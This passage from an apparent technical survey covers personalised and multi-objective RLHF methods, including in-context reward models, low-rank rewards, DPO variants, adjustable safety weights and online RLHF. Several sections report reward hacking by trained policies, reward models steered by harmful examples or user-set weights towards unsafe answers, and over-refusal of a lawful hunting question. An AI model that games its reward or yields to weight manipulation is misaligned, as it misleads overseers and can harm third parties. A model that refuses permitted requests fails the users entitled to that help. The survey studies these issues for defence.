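Low-rank methods limit how much must be learned about each person. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's data and describes each person by weights on those functions. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. For a new person, the reward functions stay fixed and only the weights are learned.

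Suppose one function gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 0, while another gives A 0 and B 1. A person who puts weight w on the first function and 1 − w on the second scores A at 2w and B at 1 − w, and so prefers A when w is above one third. Each choice the person makes narrows the likely range of w, and a few may be enough to estimate it, though they could not determine the billions of parameters in a whole network.

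The restriction also limits which preferences the method can represent. If all the shared functions reward detail, no mixture of them can describe someone who dislikes it.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to the reward model's weights. The change for each person is the product of a shared matrix and a personal one. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead uses meta-learning to train a starting point that can be adapted to a new user with a few examples.

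Low-rank structure also helps when some facts about people are available. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write the reward as xᵀΘφ, where x describes the person, φ describes the prompt and answer, and Θ is a matrix of learned weights. With 20 facts about each person and 4,096 features of the text, Θ has 81,920 entries. If Θ has rank 3, meaning that three patterns account for all the interactions, about 12,300 parameters are enough. Their upper bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one depends on the square root of the parameter count, so in this example it would be about 2.6 times smaller than with the full matrix, if the true preferences are that simple.

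### Example judgements in the reward model's input

A reward model can also take past choices directly as input. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM). The model's input starts with example comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A new prompt and a single answer to score follow. A developer can apply a different standard by changing the examples, without changing the model's weights.

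The model outputs two numbers for each answer, a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair of answers, these combine into

μ = σ(u₁ − u₂) and τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1,

where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s), which is always positive. The mean μ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that answer 1 wins. The concentration τ describes how certain the model is about that probability.

Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. If μ is 0.8 and τ is 5, the model's best estimate is 80% with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If τ is 50, the estimate is the same but the standard deviation is 6 points.

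Let z be the unknown probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. The training loss is

−E[log z] + λ(N) × KL(Beta distribution ‖ uniform distribution).

The log term moves the distribution towards the recorded choice, while the KL term pulls it back towards treating every value of z as equally likely. In the main version, λ(N) is a constant λ divided by the number of examples N, so the KL penalty weakens as N grows.

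Hong and colleagues prove that for one recorded choice the loss is lowest at

τ = 2 + 1/λ(N) and μ = (1 + 1/λ(N)) / (2 + 1/λ(N)).

With λ = 0.1, their preferred setting, the best prediction is 11/12 (about 92%) after one example, with τ = 12, and 99.4% after 16 examples, with τ = 162. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss instead keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%.

The formula also shows a weakness in the confidence output. If the labels on identical inputs split 80–20, the same derivation gives a best prediction of 75% after one example, but τ is still 12. In the ideal solution, τ depends on the number of examples and the penalty, not on whether the labels agree or the examples are relevant. Although a trained network only approximates this solution, its confidence is not a reliable measure of how well the examples reveal someone's taste.

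### What the KL penalty contributes

To test whether the model responds in proportion to its examples, Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on some of them. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a perfectly calibrated model by their definition follows the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. The calibration error is the average gap between these two percentages, expressed here as a fraction. They compared four ways of training the same model on safety data:

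| Training loss | Error with 4 examples | Error with 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, with examples in the input | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the KL penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a constant KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| ICRM with a penalty that weakens as N grows | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The Beta distribution did little without the KL penalty. Weakening the penalty as examples accumulated helped with 32 examples but not with 4.

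This kind of calibration is not always desirable. If 30% of someone's labels are wrong at random, the best way to predict their next label is to always follow the majority pattern, which is right 70% of the time. A model that randomly follows the reversed pattern on 30% of pairs is right only 58% of the time. Matching the proportion makes more sense when the examples come from a group with mixed views, or from someone who applies different standards on different occasions.

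The team also mixed examples of appropriate help with examples of appropriate refusal. More examples of help made the model better at recognising when to respond but worse at recognising when to refuse, so developers could adjust the balance gradually. With 32 examples, the area under this trade-off curve was 0.99 (the maximum is 1). The Bradley–Terry model trained with examples reached 0.93, so much of this ability came from training with examples rather than from the new loss.

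### From 1 example to 64

On RM-Bench, ICRM improved steadily with more examples from the same domain as the test pair. The baseline was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same preference data.

| Domain | 1 example | 8 examples | 64 examples | Ordinary model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 48.2 | 66.6 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 85.6 | 91.7 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Code | 50.2 | 53.7 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
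| Mathematics | 58.0 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Average | 60.5 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 70.2 |

The gain of 10.3 points only brought ICRM level with the ordinary model in the last column. ICRM needed 64 examples to match a model that used none, and its lead of 0.6 points was smaller than the variation between runs. RM-Bench mostly measures a standard that people share, so the examples could add little about individual preferences. They seem mainly to have restored a general ability to judge quality that the ordinary model already had.

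The model still had to be trained with examples. When Hong and colleagues put the same 64 examples into the ordinary model's input, its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.8%.

They also used ICRM as the reward for training a small language model on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as the examples. The trained model solved 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 51.4% when the reward came from an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when it came from a program that checked final answers. The lead over the ordinary reward model is 12 problems, and it disappeared when ICRM was used with a stronger KL penalty, where the trained model solved 50.2%.

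### Examples that favour harmful answers

Reversed examples are a clearer test of adaptation. When every example favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer, ICRM followed that preference on up to 89% of new pairs, so it was using the labels and not just the topics of the examples.

The same result means the model has no fixed minimum standard. If a user's past choices supply the examples, someone who consistently chooses dangerous answers will get a reward model that scores dangerous answers highly. A data file with the chosen and rejected columns swapped by mistake could do the same damage. An ordinary reward model is safer in this respect because it cannot adapt.

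Hong and colleagues recommend restricting who can supply unsafe examples, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters active regardless of the user's examples. A separate safety model that never receives those examples, like the one Meta trained for Llama 2, could serve as such a filter. Developers would still have to decide which preferences users may change. A preference for short answers is clearly acceptable, but past choices about medical risk or political bias are harder to classify, and the examples themselves don't show which preferences to allow.

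### When reading the examples is not enough

The labels in a user's past comparisons may have almost no effect on smaller models' predictions. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters to use four of these comparisons, then reversed labels in ways that should have reversed the prediction. Among cases the models had originally got right, the prediction changed only 14.05% of the time.

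In the test with two kinds of user, putting examples in the 0.5-billion-parameter model's input raised its accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new data was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had been asked. Explicitly telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. In the test with four kinds of user, it lowered the share of changed predictions from 21% to 8%.

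These results are consistent with the 89% for ICRM. That model had 4 billion parameters and up to 64 examples, and it had to detect a complete reversal of safety preferences, which is much easier than detecting a slight preference for honesty over helpfulness. A reward model can infer preferences from examples, but developers should check that it does so by reversing the labels.

Wang and colleagues proposed a method called preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which writes the examples into a small part of the model's weights, separately for each user. For each example, the update is

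W ← W + ηv(k⁺)ᵀ − ηv(k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction the model learns to associate with high reward, and η is the step size, set to 0.5. The layer's output for a new answer moves in the direction of v if the answer's activation resembles those of chosen answers, and in the opposite direction if it resembles those of rejected ones. Suppose the new answer's similarity is 0.6 to the chosen answer and 0.2 to the rejected one. The output then moves by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2 times v. With the labels reversed, it moves by −0.2 times v.

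In a simplified one-layer model, reversing every label exactly reverses the examples' effect on the gap between two answers' scores. The prediction may stay the same if the shared weights already strongly favour one answer. In the experiments, predictions changed in 77.81% of the reversal tests.

The table shows accuracy for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, where guessing would score about 50%. PersonalLLM is a dataset of simulated users, each with a different mixture of ten reward models' preferences.

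| Method | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Written summary of past choices | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Swap-guided vectors | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| Examples in the input | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

P-TTT came first on all three datasets, and also with the 1-billion-parameter model. Replacing its preference-based update with one designed for next-word prediction reduced accuracy to about the level of an ordinary reward model. P-TTT scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model that kept the examples in its input, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the whole model for each user.

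The poor results for written summaries and hidden vectors may not hold for larger models or longer histories. VPL scored 76.4% in its original two-user test and 50.2% here, so the performance of these methods depends heavily on the set-up. The tests also provide little evidence of how well the methods work for unfamiliar people. In the two- and four-user datasets, every kind of test user had appeared in training. PersonalLLM included 20 new users among 120, but the results combine both groups.

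### Response times as a sign of strength

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a model that reads only binary choices can fail on a new kind of person, no matter how many examples it gets. Their proof uses a very simple transformer with one layer and no softmax step. It multiplies each choice, recorded as +1 or −1, by the difference between the two answers' features, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear rule learned in training.

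The average choice does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. If one person values answer A by 1 more than answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an average choice of 0.46. If another person values A by 4 more, the average is 0.96. A linear rule that correctly converts 0.46 to 1 converts 0.96 to about 2.1, roughly half the true value of 4.

Sun and colleagues prove that a simple transformer's fixed rule cannot adapt correctly from binary choices, which is a narrower result than their claim that such adaptation is "fundamentally impossible". In their set-up, enough choices do determine the strength of a preference, because a 73% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1 and a 98% win rate to a difference of 4. Logistic regression on the new person's choices could recover both values. The earlier impossibility theorem for pooled labels is different because the data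 there lack the necessary information.

Response time offers another way to measure strength, because people usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. Sun and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one option. In this model,

difference in value = ½ × average choice / average response time.

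The average times in the example are 0.231 and 0.121 in the model's units. Half of 0.46/0.231 is 1, and half of 0.96/0.121 is 4, so a linear rule now works for both people.

They tested this on simulated people and on 42 real participants who chose between pairs of foods. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy. For the food data, the model received 16 of each person's earlier choices.

| Data | Familiar people, choices only | New people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | New people, with times |
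|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Using response times almost removed the disadvantage for new people in both tests, but slightly reduced accuracy for familiar people in the simulation. With only four earlier choices, the gain for new people in the food study was just 2.4 points.

The food task was easier than judging language model answers partly because participants had already rated every food. The model received those ratings and only had to learn how each person combined them. The theory also averages choices and response times over many people with the same preferences, because a single response time is very noisy. With long written answers, much of the recorded time would be reading time, so a slow choice could mean that two answers seemed equally good or that one of them was long.

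## How is the policy itself conditioned on preferences?

A reward model only scores answers, so two users with opposite preferences can get different answers only if the policy that writes them can tell the users apart. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask how vaccines work, and Ana wants two sentences while Ben wants a full page. A context-conditioned reward model that has learned their preferences perfectly gives the short answer a reward of 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, and swaps those rewards for the long answer. It gives a medium-length answer 0.3 for either user.

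If 60% of users are like Ana and the policy receives only the question, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the short answer, −0.2 for the long one and 0.3 for the medium one. Training therefore pushes the policy towards giving everyone the medium answer, which is nobody's first choice. InternLM2's policy could not have distinguished the two users either, because only its reward model received the added prompt. A policy that also receives each user's preference can write a short answer for Ana and a long one for Ben, with a reward of 1 each time.

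Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, tested what happens when only the policy or only the reward is conditioned on the preference. Their method, LambdaMix, adds two small sets of weights, called adapters, to a frozen language model, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A user's priorities, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, determine how the adapters are mixed to generate the answer. In training, the same percentages also weight the two reward scores. The table shows how far average scores moved for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, as the researchers changed the mixture in eleven steps.

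| What varied with the priorities in training | Range of helpfulness scores | Range of harmlessness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and reward | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Policy only | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward only | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Conditioning only the policy or only the reward on the priorities helped hardly more than conditioning neither. When only the policy varies, every mixture of adapters is trained towards the same balance, so training doesn't push them to behave differently. When only the reward varies, one policy gets conflicting rewards and learns a compromise. The comparison slightly disadvantages the reward-only version, which was trained with one mixture and then tested with ten new ones. But the same pattern appeared on a mathematics task and a rewriting task.

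### Direct preference optimisation

Several of these methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that earns the most total reward is

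π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. If y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss becomes

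−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))).

Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and makes larger changes when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. With β = 0.1, predicting a 73% chance that the chosen answer is preferred requires the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Over a 200-token answer, this is only about 5% per token.

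This is the reward model's loss in a different form, so opposite labels on the same prompt still conflict. They no longer conflict if the prompts contain different preferences.

### Multi-objective online DPO

The original version of DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Online DPO makes new pairs from the current policy's answers, which means that something has to judge them. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use several reward models for this, one per objective. Each training step works as follows:

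1. Sample a weight for each objective. The weights are nonnegative, add up to 1 and have one decimal place, so two objectives allow eleven combinations.
2. Write the weights in front of the user's query, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Sample two answers to this longer prompt from the current policy.
4. Score each answer with every reward model and add up the scores according to the weights. The reward models receive the query without the weights.
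5. Label the answer with the higher total as the chosen one, and update the policy with the DPO loss on the longer prompt.

As with ArmoRM's gate, changing the weights can change which of two answers scores higher. The same pair can then get opposite labels, but the policy can learn both labels because the prompts also differ.

The weighted sum is a simple context-conditioned reward in which the weights are the context. Each reward model can be an ordinary one trained on its own dataset, so no answer needs human labels on every objective. The method discards some information, since a win by 0.01 produces the same label as a win by 0.5.

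### Results on the Pareto frontier

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates, so improving a frontier result on one objective means doing worse on another. Average scores of (0.6, 0.6) dominate (0.5, 0.5), but neither (0.6, 0.6) nor (0.8, 0.3) dominates the other. A good method should push the frontier outwards and let users reach widely separated points on it.

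Gupta and colleagues tested two conflicts with small PaLM 2 models from Google. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness competed with harmlessness. On summaries of Reddit posts, a model of human preferences that favoured comprehensive summaries competed with a factuality score that favoured short ones. The comparison methods were:

- Rewarded Soups, which trains one policy per objective with reinforcement learning and averages their parameters
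- the same averaging with policies trained by online DPO
- reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt
- Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt

The new method's frontier dominated all of these except the averaged DPO policies, which scored highest on each single objective. Gupta and colleagues still judged the trade-offs of those policies inferior, because each specialist did badly on the objective it was not trained on.

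Those frontiers are measured with the same reward models used in training, so they could partly reflect reward hacking. As a check, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared 1,000 responses with the two criteria weighted 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8. To win, a method had to do better on one criterion and no worse on the other, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Multi-objective online DPO had win rates 3 to 15% higher than the other methods. Its smallest advantage was over reinforcement learning with the same weights in the prompt, so much of the benefit may come from putting the weights in the prompt rather than from DPO.

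The choice of training weights also mattered. On HH-RLHF, sampling mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, sampling mostly balanced weights kept the policy near one compromise.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises, as *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) points out. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. Neither of the first two beats the third on both objectives. But if the weights sum to 1, the third always totals 0.4 and one of the others always totals at least 0.5, so no weights select the compromise. A policy that picked between the two extremes with equal probability would average 0.5 on each objective, which would look good on a plot of averages, but it would never give a balanced answer to a user who wanted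 one. The paper addresses this by changing the weights during training.

### Target scores, mixed parameters and system messages

The earlier *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave the policy its context as reward scores in the prompt. The team scored existing answers with several reward models, added the scores to the prompts and trained the policy to imitate the answers. A user can then ask for particular scores. Because few of the original answers were good on several objectives, the team also had the policy generate answers to prompts with ambitious target scores, then trained it on the better ones.

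Users usually know their priorities better than their target scores, so a formula converts the weight they give each objective into a target score. With two objectives, a weight of at least 0.5 sets the target to the maximum score, and a weight of 0.2 sets it 40% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. The whole procedure took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five separate policies trained by reinforcement learning.

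*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) puts the preference into the model's parameters. It combines parameters for different objectives and trains one steerable model across many trade-offs. Rewarded Soups mixes its specialist models only after training, so it never optimises the mixtures themselves. On two summarisation datasets, the trained mixtures gave better trade-offs than existing methods. Gupta and colleagues object that mixing parameters for every query raises the cost of serving many users with different weights.

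*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) conditions the model on preferences written in prose, which can express requests that numbers cannot, such as "assume I know basic Python but show me several approaches". For each of 66,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages with different values and an answer to suit each message. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, called Janus, on the resulting 197,000 examples.

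With new system messages, Janus tied or beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned model in 75.2% of human judges' comparisons, and GPT-4 in 66.4%. Training on the same varied answers without the system messages lowered the average rating from 4.17 to 4.01 out of 5, so stating the preferences helped, but part of the benefit came from the answers. Janus learned mainly by imitation, and that training used no reward to check whether an answer had followed its message.

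### Successors from 2026

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) addressed the choice of training weights. Its method, MAESTRO, puts a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in the prompt and trains the policy with PPO on the weighted reward. A second algorithm keeps adjusting how often each combination of weights appears, favoring those for which the policy currently earns the least reward. A low reward could also mean that a trade-off is simply difficult, so the extra training may not always go where it would help most.

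The team tried three fixed ways of sampling weights, and none worked well everywhere. The one that favoured balanced weights was the best for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. Reinforcement learning with a conditioned policy also need not take much compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 20.12 for Rewards-in-Context and 101.94 for eleven separate policies.

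Lee, Cho and Park also rescored the answers with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores for Rewards-in-Context fell sharply. Its policy had apparently learned to raise the training reward models' scores rather than to make answers more helpful or harmless. Writing a preference in the prompt therefore does not by itself prevent reward hacking, although other methods change training prompts for that purpose.

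Results for LambdaMix, the adapter method from November 2026, suggest that adapters work better than prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights in a prompt moved average helpfulness by 0.300, compared with 1.931 for LambdaMix. With equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher on both objectives. The gap was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where LambdaMix moved helpfulness by 0.787 and a method from *One Model for All* (2026) moved it by 0.577.

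These results are hard to reconcile with the wide frontiers that MAESTRO obtained from prompts. The two studies used different base models, reward models and ways of sampling weights. Neither tested the other's method or multi-objective online DPO, so they do not show whether prompts or adapters work better. Adapters need little extra storage, since LambdaMix adds about 13 million parameters to a model with 9 billion.

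### Who sets the weights

A user could set the weights with a slider, or a company could set them for its own product. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) infers them from each prompt, so nobody has to set them by hand. But as with ArmoRM's gate, Ana and Ben would get the same weights if their prompts contained only the question.

Individual settings also assume that each person can have a separate answer. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on feedback from several teachers with conflicting preferences, producing a set of policies with different trade-offs from which each stakeholder could pick one. This works if each stakeholder has their own robot, but people who share one still have to agree on its policy.

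When a user states no preference, the simplest solution is to use default weights chosen by the developer. Equal weights can favor the objective whose scores vary more. For example, if two answers differ by 0.6 in helpfulness and by 0.1 in harmlessness, the more helpful answer gets the higher total even if it is less harmless. LambdaMix reduces this problem by rescaling each reward across a group of answers before applying the weights.

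*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) instead maximises every objective that the user leaves out. If the user specifies no objectives, training reduces to ordinary DPO. Janus also handled missing preferences well. Its ratings fell only slightly without a system message, even though every training example had included one. Multi-objective online DPO also puts weights in every training prompt, but Gupta and colleagues do not report how the policy behaves without them.

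Any default applies one standard to everyone who does not change it. Those users still face the problems of pooled preferences, and the harm from a poor default can outweigh the benefits of a good slider.

### Should safety be adjustable?

The case for adjustable preference weights is that too much caution makes a model useless for some legitimate requests. Lee, Cho and Park asked MAESTRO which animals people can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Hunting is legal in many places, so the answer with equal weights was probably the best default. If the weights were fixed, the developer would still be making this value judgement, but for everyone.

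The argument against letting users lower harmlessness is that it can hurt people who never agreed to the setting, whereas Ana's preference for short answers affects only Ana. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning suggested writing a fake résumé and inventing qualifications, while the one trained with multi-objective online DPO advised against the plan and listed the risks. Two models given the same weight can therefore differ greatly in safety.

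Target scores also create a safety risk. In Rewards-in-Context, a weight of zero on harmlessness sets the target to the lowest harmlessness score in the training data, whereas a policy trained on weighted rewards would merely ignore harmlessness. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request scores that produce harmful outputs, and they recommend additional checks and filters.

Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. A minimum weight on harmlessness is a weak restriction because enough helpfulness can compensate for harm. With the invented scores from the ArmoRM example, the robbery plan still scores higher than the refusal, 0.58 to 0.48, when harmlessness has a weight of 0.4.

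The policy may not follow the weights closely either. On a question about manipulative marketing, LambdaMix's answer scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness. It scored 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness, which was higher than the 5.8 it scored with equal weights. Gupta and colleagues say that weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

Prompts raise a further problem, because a user might type competing weights into the query. Adapter mixtures are easier to protect, since the developer's software can set them separately from the text. Janus's designers acknowledged that flexible system messages might make jailbreaks easier, and they included a harmlessness value in every training message. Janus produced less toxic text than Mistral's instruction-tuned model on a standard test, but that test did not measure the effect of deliberately harmful system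 messages.

It is better to let users adjust caution about lawful activities that mainly put themselves at risk, and to keep limits on serious harm to others outside the adjustable weights. A separate safety filter could enforce those limits, or training could multiply the whole weighted reward by a fixed safety score, as OpenAI did with the helpfulness reward for GPT-5. This design has to separate kinds of harm that a single harmlessness score combines, or a user who wants fewer refusals about hunting will also get fewer refusals about fraud. MAESTRO, LambdaMix and multi-objective online DPO all give harmlessness a single adjustable weight, so their experiments do not show how well this separation would work.

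## How do online variants of RLHF handle conflicting labels and new exploits?

Context can explain why existing labels disagree, but it adds no labels for the new kinds of answer a policy learns to write. Online RLHF adds these labels by collecting judgements on the current policy's answers, usually in rounds.

### Why a fixed reward model becomes inaccurate

Suppose an answer's true value depends only on its length. Answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words are worth −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4. The reward model learns from answers of 100 to 200 words and can only represent a straight line. The best line rises by 3 for every 100 words and ranks all the training pairs correctly. But it scores a 500-word answer 9 points above a 200-word one, when the longer answer is really 3 points worse. More labels on short answers would not correct this error.

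Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model that best predicts human choices between the original model's answers is usually not the one that best predicts choices between the current policy's answers. Unlimited labels on the original model's answers would not close this gap if no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so unlimited data would eventually include answers the original model rarely writes, such as 500-word ones, but they would be too small a share of the data to change the fit much.

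They propose a correction that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected) / (π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected)).

In the main test, a small language model wrote summaries and a larger reward model stood in for human judges. The summaries beat reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the new method.

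The weights may explain little of that gain. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, so a pair that the current policy was e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to generate counted at most about 10% more. They also used the previous stage's policy as the reference for the KL penalty. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also can't supply judgements that no annotator made.

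### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained a new reward model and policy about once a week. Crowdworkers then talked with the new policy, and their conversations supplied comparisons for the next round of training. As the answers improved, choosing between them became harder. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between answers from the initial models, but only 67% of choices between answers from the online policies.

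Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to one trained on the earlier data, but the online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, the team trained two more 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only answers from the initial models. The other also included answers from the online policies and answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several samples. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain did not come only from more labels.

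Even with weekly updates, the reward models predicted more improvement across successive policies than crowdworkers' ratings showed. The controlled experiment used only helpfulness data, so it did not test how online training handles the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### InternLM2's fast and slow paths

Cai and colleagues combined their conditional reward model with online updates and called the result COOL RLHF, for "conditional online". They intended the conditioning to reconcile conflicting preferences and the updates, which followed two paths, to reduce reward hacking.

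The fast path repairs specific exploits. After each round of PPO, Cai and colleagues looked for ways the policy had learned to earn reward without giving better answers. They then built preference pairs that exposed each exploit, using answers from early and late versions of that round's policy. They report that adding 20 to 100 such pairs was enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a particular exploit, but they give no measurements from before and after a repair.

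One hundred pairs would be about 0.004% of the 2.4 million in the main dataset. They could still be enough because an exploit is often conspicuous and all the new labels agree about it. InternLM2's focal loss probably helped too. A pair where the reward model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.1 contributes about 550 times as much loss as one where it gives 0.9.

Comparing early and late answers is risky because late answers may also contain real improvements. If they are better organised but also full of empty praise, the reward model could learn to penalise good organisation. Teams can reduce this risk by choosing pairs that differ in little except the exploit.

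The slow path is meant to give general accuracy on high-scoring answers. Professional annotators compare answers from the model before RLHF, from early PPO and from late PPO. Comparing answers takes time, so each round uses only the human labels available when it starts, and these might not cover the latest policy's answers. The fast path can respond to a new exploit in the meantime.

Over three rounds, the team collected thousands of repair pairs and online preferences for the fast path. It also used all the existing human labels on earlier models' answers.

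### InternLM2 before and after RLHF

InternLM released versions of its chat models from before and after RLHF. The first four benchmarks in the table use an AI judge to rate conversations. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey exact instructions, such as including a keyword or writing in lower case. The rest are exams.

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
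| AlpacaEval, win rate | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| CompassArena (Chinese), win rate | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| AlignBench (Chinese), out of 10 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 60.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| AGIEval | 49.0 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| GAOKAO (Chinese) | 57.3 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.3 |

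The chat scores rose substantially and the exam scores hardly changed, but IFEval fell at both model sizes, by 6.5 points for the larger model. This is a little worrying because IFEval is the only one of the five chat benchmarks that does not depend on a judge's taste. RLHF may have taught the models a style that AI judges score highly while making them worse at following exact instructions. Scores on data analysis with a code interpreter rose by 9 points at both sizes, but scores on code tasks with long inputs fell by 7 to 8 points.

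These figures measure the effect of the whole pipeline, including the conditional reward model, the focal loss, both online paths and three rounds of PPO. An extra loss on pre-training text, meant to preserve existing knowledge, may explain the stable exam scores. Cai and colleagues tested the system prompts separately, but only for their effect on the reward model's accuracy. The chat gains therefore cannot be credited to the online updates, and they do not directly measure reward hacking.

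### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Measuring overoptimisation after every round would take many human labels. In 2023, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced an experiment that replaces the human labelers with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the pairs used to train a smaller reward model, then scores the policy's answers to show whether they have really improved.

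Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended this to four rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models trained on the gold model's labels had either 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. They then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL penalty of only 0.0001. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

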